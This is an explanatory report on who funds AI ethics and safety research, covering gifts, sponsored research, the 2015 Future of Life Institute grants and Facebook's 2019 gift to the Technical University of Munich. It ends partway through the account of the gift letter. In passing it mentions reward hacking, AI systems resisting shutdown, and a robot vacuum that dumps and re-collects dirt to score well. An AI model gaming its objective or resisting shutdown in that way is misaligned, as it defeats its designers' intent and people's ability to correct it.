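# Who funds research on beneficial and robust AI, and how the money shapes what is studied

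## How money reaches academic research on AI ethics and safety

Universities rarely fund research entirely from their own budgets. Researchers who study whether artificial intelligence (AI) is fair, safe and under human control also get money from technology companies, the laboratories that build the leading AI models, foundations, wealthy donors and governments. The companies and laboratories sell the systems under study, and many of the donors made their fortunes in the same industry. Critics think this compromises the research, while defenders reply that the research has to be funded somehow.

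### Ethics research and safety research

AI ethics research covers the moral and social effects of AI, such as bias, privacy, accountability and who gains or loses from its use. A typical study tests whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems that fail, are misused, or pursue the wrong goals. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One of its standard problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in training without doing the task its designers intended.

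AI ethics and AI safety research both took shape in the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Ethics researchers gathered around principles such as fairness and transparency, and around two conferences that began in 2018, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that might escape human control, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned such worries into five engineering problems. It also points to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and careers and counts the risk of human extinction among its priorities.

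The two fields share research problems more than they share researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Racial disparity and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions came up almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) came up almost only in the safety papers. Both groups worried about systems that nobody can interpret. Ethics researchers asked whether people turned down by an automated system get an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers tried to read a model's inner workings to monitor and control it. Both also studied unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and ways of teaching human values to machines.

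Even so, 95.4% of the papers ignored the other field's concerns or mentioned them only in passing. A language model sorted the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of its decisions by hand. Roytburg and Miller found a similar divide in a network of authors from 6,442 conference papers, where 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

AI ethics and AI safety compete for the same money. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to remote catastrophes takes talent and grants away from helping people whom AI harms now. Some engineers answer that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a system. A funder that prefers one field therefore takes a side in this dispute, even if unintentionally.

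### Who pays

Technology companies are the most visible funders. Companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM spend millions of dollars a year on university laboratories, professorships, doctoral programmes and conferences, according to *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, an analysis from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Writers on the subject call the largest of these companies Big Tech, though each study chooses which companies to include.

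AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build leading AI models. They overlap with Big Tech, since Google owns DeepMind. They also overlap with universities. Kasirzadeh, for instance, lists posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. Laboratories have an unusually direct interest in safety research because they need to know how their own models will behave.

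Private foundations hold money that a donor has set aside, and their staff usually choose the grants. Other donors give directly. In either case, a donor who made a fortune from a technology company is a separate funder from the company, though the two are easy to confuse. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, gave $50 million to Bowdoin College in Maine for research and teaching on AI ethics. *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025), an article from the University of Southern California, first describes this as his donation and two paragraphs later as "Netflix's initiative".

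Funding from a company differs from a donation by someone who used to work at one, partly because different people decide how the money is spent. A company's managers answer to its shareholders for what the company gets in return, while a donor answers to nobody in particular. The conflicts of interest also differ. Research might reflect badly on a company's products. A donor may have sold every share long ago, or may still own a large stake, sit on boards and share the industry's view of what matters. Assessing a donor's conflict of interest therefore requires looking at their holdings and opinions, because the name of their former employer reveals very little about either.

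Governments fund research through agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which traditionally picks projects through peer review, the judgement of other scientists. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who commented on the Princeton analysis, considered the NSF "fairly well insulated from political influences". That insulation is less certain now. In July 2026 members of Congress questioned the White House science adviser about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and about a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money. The adviser said NSF awards would still go by merit, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

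Governments also set topics. The White House asked for $2.8 billion for federal AI research and development in the 2026 fiscal year and listed six focus areas, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026). One area, security and resilience, includes two safety topics, the interpretability and controllability of AI systems. None is about fairness or bias. The same budget would cut the NSF's spending on all computing research from $2,015 million in 2024 to $836 million. Congress need not follow these requests.

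Private investment in AI far exceeds public funding. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, against about $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants for AI in total from 2013 to 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because private investment pays for data centres and new companies as well as research. A closer comparison is from 2021, when the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI and Google spent about as much on DeepMind, according to Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Ethics and safety research is a small part of each of these sums.

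### The instruments

Money can reach a university in several legal forms, and the form largely decides who controls the topic, the researcher and the publication.

An unrestricted gift is money given to a university or researcher without a contracted deliverable. Columbia University's published rules for staff bar the donor from directing appointments or research, pushing the work towards a point of view, approving a change of researcher, or receiving data and analysis in return. The donor may ask for progress reports. *Contract Accord 11*, guidance from UIDP, a joint body of universities and companies, lets a company reserve its gift for a particular field, laboratory or researcher, but not take the money back. The donor can therefore choose the broad topic and often the researcher, but the researcher decides what to publish.

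However, "unrestricted" describes only what happens after the award. Companies often choose whom to fund through a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply that names the topics they will support. Amazon's *Think Big call for proposals* (2025) offered one-time unrestricted gifts of up to $100,000, with the final amount set by a panel. Applicants had to describe "potential applications of your work to Amazon", although the published criteria were transformative potential, scientific quality and readiness. Amazon's regular awards programme funds areas "relevant to Amazon", including fairness in AI, according to Boston University's *Funding Opportunity* (2025). In the spring 2026 round, Amazon kept no intellectual property, encouraged winners to publish and assigned each an Amazon contact to offer advice, according to the University at Albany's *Amazon Science* notice. Amazon therefore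 has much more say before the award than after it, though researchers who hope to win again have some reason to stay close to the listed topics.

A sponsored research agreement pays for a defined project and sets terms on results, publication and ownership, which gives the sponsor more control than a gift would. Under Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Research Policy*, the proposal names the key staff, the sponsor must approve any change to them, and the sponsor can demand repayment if the university does not carry out the plan. Columbia distinguishes grants, where the researcher typically proposes the project and directs the inquiry, from contracts, where the sponsor typically proposes it and may receive patents or early access to results.

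Publication is the one thing universities guard closely even in these agreements. Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) gives sponsors up to 30 days to read a manuscript, with a possible 30 more. They can comment, look for patentable material and have their own confidential information removed, but they cannot demand other changes. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* generally limits the total delay to 90 days. Under these rules, a sponsor would find it hard to use a contract to suppress an unwelcome result at either university.

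Some arrangements mix the two forms. At a Columbia University centre linked to Amazon, the call for proposals sets the themes, an advisory group reviews the applications, and the money comes as either a gift or sponsored research. The centre "strongly" encourages proposals that include an Amazon researcher.

In a jointly funded public programme, a government agency and a company fund a single call for proposals. They agree on the topics, the agency's reviewers normally choose the researchers, and the researchers publish as they would with any public grant. The research's independence depends heavily on a firewall, a rule that keeps the company from choosing projects or judging results. Even with a firewall around the review, the company may have helped to write the call itself.

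An endowed institute lives on the income from a large gift. The donor settles the subject once, in the founding agreement, and that choice can last for decades. The university then hires the staff, who choose their own projects and publish freely. Columbia lets donors attach conditions, such as hiring someone to fill a professorship, and permits an advisory committee if the university appoints most of its members. An institute that depends on yearly instalments is in a weaker position, because the funder can stop paying.

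A fellowship supports a person, often a doctoral student or a recent graduate. The funder or a selection panel chooses the fellow, who can usually choose a topic within a stated field and decide what to publish. Fellowships influence research by affecting who gets to stay in it, and that influence may not show for years.

Conference sponsors pay for a presence at the event, while a committee of researchers, at least formally, chooses the papers and speakers. Princeton CITP looked at sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found that top sponsors often gave more than $50,000 each. At one 2021 conference, that sum bought 34 benefits. In Dietterich's experience as an organiser, registration fees covered the core costs and company money paid for extras such as student travel, so a conference could survive without it. There is little evidence beyond individual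 cases. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies came mainly from medicine and public health.

Free computing and model access can be worth more than cash. Amazon's autumn 2025 awards typically included $70,000–80,000 in cash, plus up to $40,000–250,000 in cloud credits depending on the programme, according to the University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025). Researchers can spend these credits only on Amazon's services. Access to models matters even more, because companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, by Stanford HAI's count. Researchers can choose only questions that their access allows them to study, and the terms of use may limit what they can test or report. Chesterman and Loy warn that companies can restrict or withdraw free access at any time. Public computing facilities, such as the US National AI Research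 Resource and Britain's Isambard-AI, reduce dependence on company machines but do not provide access to companies' unreleased models.

### Biased answers and a biased agenda

Funding can change the answers researchers reach or the questions they ask. A field's research agenda is the set of questions its researchers consider worth asking.

A familiar worry is that industry funding biases results, and there are many examples from outside technology. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that scientists with tobacco money were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. It also compares two uses of the p-value in research involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. The p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a result, so smaller values count as stronger evidence. Meta's internal researchers accepted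 values below 0.1 when they measured benefits to users' well-being. A later collaboration on the 2020 US election found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the effect no longer counted as significant, though it would have under the internal researchers' looser standard. This doesn't prove manipulation, because the correction is good practice and different teams ran the studies.

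Outsiders can find this sort of problem from the numbers in the papers, but they can't detect a biased research agenda that way. Without changing any results, a company can fund scientists who already work in a way that suits it (industrial selection), or fund sound research on some other cause of harm (industrial distraction). Princeton CITP gives the example of privacy, which a technology company may define quite differently from a consumer group. If the company funds only proposals that use its definition, the resulting papers may all be correct but still leave the consumer group's questions unanswered.

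The usual safeguards also do little to limit a company's influence over which topics are studied. Peer reviewers can check the methods only of papers that were written. Disclosure statements identify who paid for a study but not which proposals went unfunded. Columbia's rules on gifts and Harvard's on publication protect researchers from pressure over their results, but they don't cover a company's choice of topics for its call for proposals.

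Dietterich doubts that companies control the research agenda. He suggests that they have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the agenda inside the companies. He also argues that there is nothing to control where universities, industry and government already agree, as they do on many priorities, such as making systems more reliable, more private and easier to explain. This seems right for much of the technical work. But Dietterich makes an exception for questions about who gains and loses power when companies deploy AI at scale. He wants universities to act as a counterweight to industry on these questions, with steady money from governments and foundations, and he warns researchers to be ready for company funding to disappear.

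Showing that a company distorted what the field studies requires some idea of what the researchers it funded would have studied without the money. A list of what the company paid for is not enough, because every funder, including governments, picks topics.

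## The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants for "robust and beneficial" AI

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity in the Boston area, awarded about $7 million for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Most of the money came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The rest came from the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. The institute published its call for proposals and every award, and Open Philanthropy later published its opinion of which projects would have gone ahead anyway. Readers can use these records to trace a research agenda from a conference to a list of grants.

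### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The programme grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the institute, paid for the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a committee of eleven, five of them from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. The others were academics, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president. The organisers barred journalists and required participants to get permission before sharing one another's remarks.

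The sessions covered AI's effect on the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical rapid self-improvement by an AI system. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

The conference led to an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. The letter argued that AI research had mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose, and it called for more work on making systems do what people want. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and 8,600 people had by the end of the year. Signatories included the heads of AI research at Facebook and Microsoft. The wording was broad enough to cover very different worries, and an early signatory writing in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence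 should benefit society, not create threats* took it to include research on how people who lose their jobs to AI could still prosper.

The priorities document was much more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed short-term questions in economics, in law and ethics, and in computer science. They split the computer science into four problems:

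- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that meeting those requirements does not cause unwanted behaviour.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means letting people correct the system once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between the first two. If its instructions are to pick up as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and pick up the same dirt again. An engineer could prove that the robot follows its instructions, but the instructions would still be wrong.

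The long-term list had no separate headings for economics or law. It kept the four computer science headings and applied them to systems that might rewrite their own code, gather resources or resist being switched off. The document already treated the distant future mainly as an engineering problem before there was any money to distribute.

### Musk's donation and the different totals

Musk announced a $10 million donation on 15 January. He said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Most of the money was meant for technical research, and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme*).

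The institute's published procedure gave Musk no role in choosing projects. Reviewers ranked the proposals, the institute made recommendations, and a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the grants. However, Musk's donation provided at most $6 million for the first round, in instalments of $2 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

Published accounts put the programme at $10 million, $11 million or $7 million because they count different things. Musk pledged $10 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which explains the Future of Life Institute's headline, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute awarded about $7 million in July 2015 and held back $4 million for later.

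The Future of Life Institute's figures for the size of the first round differ. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, which is close to the sum of Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution, but the awards listed in the report add up to $6,704,830. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million, perhaps because some budgets changed after the announcement.

### What the call for proposals asked for

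The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the competition to research that would make AI more robust or beneficial, "explicitly focusing not on the standard goal of making AI more capable", and gave priority to work that would keep AI safe "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could qualify for priority by studying advanced future AI directly, or by studying a near-term problem if solving it was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution.

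A researcher who wanted to study whether hiring software unfairly rejected women could apply for a grant in 2015, since fairer software would be more beneficial. To get priority, though, the researcher had to argue that the work would also help with far more capable systems. That argument was easy to make for someone studying how to stop a superintelligent machine from resisting shutdown. The first applicant therefore started at a disadvantage and had a good reason to change the project or apply elsewhere.

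The institute also published a rough budget. It expected to spend about 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, though it would adjust these shares to the applications it received. It wanted to support research that other funders would neglect, so projects likely to win money from the NSF, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a company would usually be poor candidates. This rule was sensible for a small funder, but it left many present-day problems to other funders, who might not pay for them.

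Applicants for project grants first had to explain in 300 to 500 words why their work was "topical" and "impactful", as the call defined those terms. Some winning proposals closely echoed the call. Peter Asaro's project on legal liability concerned artificial agents that "supersede current capabilities". Vincent Conitzer hoped that teaching moral judgement to machines would make them "more robust and beneficial". Benja Fallenstein's abstract cited the priorities document.

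It is hard to tell whether these researchers changed their plans or only how they described them. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned that the institute would not fund existing research programmes recast to fit the call. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) nevertheless reported growing concern about projects that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. If this was common, the call changed the research less than the list of awards suggests.

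The institute also kept some control after the award. A committee reviewed multi-year grants annually and could stop, cut or increase them, depending partly on whether the work still followed the original proposal. The institute said it preferred projects that would release their papers and software freely.

### Who received the money

About 300 researchers asked for $105 million in total. A panel screened the short proposals, outside experts reviewed the full ones, and the panel then ranked them. Roughly one applicant in eight won a grant, and the institute awarded about one dollar for every fifteen requested.

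The table counts each of the 37 grants once, under the main subject of its title and published summary. The amounts come from the institute's annual report.

| Subject | Lead researchers | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical safety | Aiken, Christiano, Dietterich, Ermon, Evans, Fallenstein, Herd, Kumar, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Parkes, Platzer, Rubinstein, Russell, Sotala, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weller, Ziebart | 20 | $3,131,883 | 46.7% |
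| Oxford and Cambridge policy centre | Bostrom | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22.4% |
| Ethics | Conitzer, Rossi, Weld, Wooldridge | 4 | $800,000 | 11.9% |
| Outreach and education | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach | 4 | $448,807 | 6.7% |
| Forecasting and strategy | Baum, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman | 4 | $293,930 | 4.4% |
| Economics | Webb, Wellman | 2 | $276,318 | 4.1% |
| Law and regulation | Asaro, Roff | 2 | $253,892 | 3.8% |
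| Total | | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The ethics figure relies on a broad definition of ethics. It includes work by Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld, who all planned to build moral rules or judgement into machines, which is largely a programming problem. Only Michael Wooldridge's $125,000 project, a code of ethics for AI researchers, was about how people should behave. No title on the list mentions bias, discrimination or privacy, although David Parkes's plans for systems of many AIs included algorithms that protect privacy.

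Computer science received 57% of the money, counting the three machine-ethics projects, compared with the 50% the institute had expected. Policy and forecasting, including the centre, received 27% instead of 20%. Law, ethics and economics received 10% and education 7%, each below the expected 15%. The institute did not publish the rejected proposals, so the difference could reflect either the reviewers' preferences or a shortage of good applications in those fields.

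The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its leader, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had recently published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the dangers of machines that surpass people. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* that the centre would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI". The field was small enough that a grant of this size could change which institution led it. The grant would make the Oxford institute the world's largest group working on smarter-than-human AI, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

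Most of the other projects were less futuristic. Michael Wellman studied the risk that trading algorithms pose to financial markets, Heather Roff catalogued weapons that already had some autonomous functions, and André Platzer worked on ways to prove that AI-controlled cars and aircraft are safe. The reviewers evidently accepted plenty of near-term work as a first step towards long-term safety. At least nine grants dealt mainly with AI that equals or surpasses people. They received $2.38 million, or 35% of the total, but only about $876,000 of that went to projects other than the centre.

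The conference and the grants involved many of the same people. Thirteen of the 37 lead researchers appear in the Puerto Rico group photograph, and their projects received $3.32 million, just under half of the money. Russell, Rossi and Bart Selman had helped organise the conference, and Russell and Rossi also sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. This overlap doesn't show favouritism, because few academics worked on these questions in 2015 and the organisers had invited many of them. But people who had helped define the questions were unusually well placed to propose ways to answer them.

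### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start because it saw an unusual chance to help build a new academic field. After the first round of review, its staff concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. They did not expect Musk's contribution to rise. The requirement to spend $2 million a year for three years also made it hard to fund one- and two-year projects without leaving some money unused.

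Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it feared talented researchers would lose interest in AI safety if the programme rejected them. It thought some of the projects would be funded elsewhere, but considered encouraging the researchers worth paying for anyway.

About eight of the 37 funded projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. It did not name them. Some might have been funded without its grant if the institute had given the other projects less. After reading their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

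Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection before it had formally committed any money. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. Four of those won funding, making up one in nine of all the grants awarded. Open Philanthropy believes that none of the four would have advanced without his support.

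According to GiveWell's account, Open Philanthropy's staff thought the proposals were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's poll of reviewers had implied. They also noticed a problem with the budgets. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although its call for proposals had put the lower end for project grants at about $100,000. Ten of the 32 research projects ended up below that figure. Many of the three-year grants averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

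Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because the budgets were small, which might also help explain why deep learning was under-represented. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, underlies nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Fuxin Li's $121,642 study of when deep networks make mistakes was one of the few projects centred on it. If Open Philanthropy was right, advice about budgets unintentionally moved the programme away from the technology that mattered most.

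Open Philanthropy's 2017 review comes closest to estimating what would have happened without the money. It identified four projects that seemed especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects were also somewhat likely to have gone ahead in a similar form. On these figures, the programme probably changed what a substantial minority of the teams studied.

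That estimate should be treated with some caution. Open Philanthropy had not examined the projects in depth and said it had low confidence in its judgements. Many of those judgements came from Daniel Dewey, who was in charge of its grants on AI risk by 2017. Dewey had co-written the priorities document and helped to run the competition while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, which shared the largest grant. He had good reason to think well of the programme, so his doubts about it are probably more informative than his praise.

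### Asilomar and the second call

Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops by the time of Open Philanthropy's review. Open Philanthropy's contribution also supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, held at a major machine-learning conference in 2016. The institute's agenda may have reached government funders too. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. Private donors can influence far more research money than they spend if public agencies adopt their questions.

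In January 2017 the institute followed the Puerto Rico meeting with a larger one at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The attendees discussed a draft list of principles for AI, and the organisers kept those that at least 90% of attendees supported. The resulting 23 Asilomar AI Principles cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. They range from privacy and sharing the benefits of AI to strict controls on systems that improve themselves.

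One principle holds that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including questions in economics, law, ethics and social studies. The Future of Life Institute cited this principle as a reason for its own grants in its next call for proposals, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*. The institute had also organised the conference that endorsed the principle. The attendees' support was real, since they could have rejected the text, but the institute had chosen whom to invite.

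The 2018 call was also narrower than the principle, focusing on "technical research or other projects enabling development of AI" that would be beneficial and robust. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $100,000, mainly to organise a call for technical research. The institute had planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas seemed most promising after the first round. Lawyers and economists had received little in that round, so they had few results to support their case for the second.

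### Present harms and distant risks

Some critics thought the subject was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others thought discussing it was harmful. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the New York Times in 2016 that talk of an existential threat distracted from AI systems that were already worsening inequality at work and in the courts.

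Russell and colleagues answered the first objection by comparing safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They argued that a modest investment in the research makes sense if there is any appreciable chance of AI surpassing people. They pointed out that eminent scientists had been badly wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They also rejected the label "anti-AI", arguing that researchers have a duty to ensure that their work benefits people.

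The insurance argument justifies spending some money on distant risks, and $7 million was tiny compared with the industry's investment in AI. But it doesn't establish how much to spend on those risks compared with present ones, which was Crawford's point.

Tegmark answered the charge of distraction by saying that frightening stories about killer robots were themselves the distraction from "the real issues posed by future AI", a phrase that still puts the real issues in the future. The institute has a better defence in its priorities document, which it could fairly cite as evidence that its agenda had room for present harms. The document starts with short-term problems, including unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons, and warns that the losses from automation may fall unevenly by race, class and gender.

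Its awards had much less room for them. The programme funded near-term research on weapons, markets and unreliable software, but no project had discrimination as its stated subject. Crawford's objection therefore seems right about the choice of topics. It is less clear that the programme took anything away from research on discrimination, because Musk's donation was new money and the institute tried to avoid projects that other funders would support. Any loss would have been in the attention of researchers, journalists and officials, which is much harder to measure than money.

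The institute's framing influenced how some grantees presented their field. An Oxford team it funded promised readers a broad introduction to the ethical issues in AI, and Oxford University's *What are the issues* directed readers to the institute's open letter.

### What the grantees did later

The most direct successor to the 2015 programme was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell set up with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Two other 2015 grantees, Selman and Wellman, joined him as collaborators. The center's planned topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. Russell's 2015 grant of $342,727, the largest to any single research project, had been for closely related work.

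Several grantees later shaped how companies train AI. Paul Christiano, who received $50,000 to study human oversight, moved to OpenAI and helped develop methods for training systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Long Ouyang, who received $99,750 to make software infer what its users really meant, later led the OpenAI study that used such methods to make language models follow instructions. Christiano and Steinhardt also wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and three others in 2016. Rossi took charge of AI ethics at IBM.

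Other grantees stayed outside the companies. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) describes how Katja Grace's $49,310 grant helped pay for a part-time researcher at AI Impacts, a small forecasting project. Thomas Dietterich, at Oregon State University, received $200,000 to study how AI systems can act cautiously in situations their designers did not foresee. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

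The programme was not responsible for all of this. Christiano, Steinhardt and Grace attended the Puerto Rico conference before any grants were available, and Russell had published on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998. For researchers like these, the money mostly supported an existing interest. It probably made more difference to established computer scientists such as Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, who could add a safety project to a conventional career and make the subject more respectable.

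## Facebook and the ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich

In January 2019 Facebook (now Meta) promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) $7.5 million over five years to set up an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Facebook and TUM set out their rules in a private gift letter, whereas the Future of Life Institute had published its rules before anyone applied for its money. For most of the first year, the public could rely only on Facebook and TUM's own accounts of the letter's contents.

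The sum was worth about €6.5 million. Some German reports rounded it up to €6.6 million, and the Belgian technology site Computable mistakenly gave it as $6.5 million.

### The announcement

Facebook and the university both presented the institute as independent. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela, then Facebook's director of applied machine learning, wrote that AI posed problems "which industry alone cannot answer". The institute would study safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, and would also look for other funders.

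Its director, Christoph Lütge, had held a chair in business ethics at TUM since 2010. He had recently joined AI4People, a European AI ethics initiative that Facebook also worked with, so the company already had a connection to him.

TUM announced that Facebook was supporting the institute "without further specifications". It placed the institute inside its Munich Center for Technology in Society, founded in 2012, which already employed 58 researchers. The university described the gift as a way to speed up its existing plans for the humanities and social sciences. Facebook's money therefore probably did more to expand and speed up work TUM already wanted to do than to create its interest in that work.

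In a line that fits poorly with the rest of its announcement, Facebook said it would "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals" and so make them "more actionable and impactful". Giving advice does not amount to having a veto, and Lütge said that researchers would share opinions with Facebook "but with others too". However, researchers settle what they will study when they write a proposal, and comments from the main funder at that stage are hard to ignore.

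Press reports also made the funding sound more secure than it was. Bloomberg's *Facebook Endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM* called the gift an endowment, but Facebook had promised only five years of payments.

### What the governments knew

Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked within days how TUM would protect the institute from its funder. The state's science ministry replied that Facebook had attached no conditions and could have no influence, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019). The ministry added that an independent international advisory board would safeguard the research agenda and that TUM's fundraising code applied to the gift.

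Members of the Left party asked the federal government similar questions. The government replied, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), that money from business gives universities extra income and does not call their independence into question. It acknowledged that it had no details of the agreement, and it left the decision and any safeguards to the university.

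In *Zusammenarbeit der TU München mit Facebook*, the Bavarian Social Democrats Arnold, Flisek and colleagues (2019) asked the state government to explain what the €6.5 million would pay for and how it could guarantee free research. They also asked why Bavarian researchers had to rely on companies for work on AI when the government claimed to give digital policy the highest importance. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Zusammenarbeit der TU München mit Facebook* (2019) records that the parliament adopted the request on 8 May. The vote committed the government to a written and oral report, but the members who voted for it did not necessarily share the Social Democrats' view of Facebook.

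In July Osgyan asked the ministry whether it knew what was in the contract and how it was worded. The ministry did not have the text, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). It nevertheless repeated, citing TUM, that Facebook had made no stipulations of any kind. It also repeated that Facebook could exert no influence, and said the government had no concerns.

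The ministry was therefore mostly repeating the university's own assurance, which adds little to the evidence. A ministry can reasonably trust a public university, and Bavarian universities decide for themselves whether to accept company money. But the ministry also said that they may accept it only if the funder cannot influence the content of research, and it declared this condition met without having the document that set the terms.

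### The gift letter

The institute officially opened in October 2019 (AIwire, *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened*, 2019). On 11 December the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, reported on the agreement. Someone had apparently leaked the gift letter and a separate research contract between Facebook and the university.

A week later Osgyan (2019), in *Kooperation zwischen der Technischen Universität München und Facebook*, asked the Bavarian government whether the following terms were real:

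- Facebook would pay in instalments and could withhold later ones without giving a reason.
- The university would need Facebook's written permission to change how it used the money.
- Facebook had expectations about who would fill certain posts.
- The money would last only five years, although by Osgyan's account TUM's fundraising code called for ten.

Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University and an early critic of the gift, wrote about the letter in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel under a headline that translates as "A telling secret contract with Facebook". The letter named Lütge as director, and the university needed Facebook's prior written approval to appoint anyone else.

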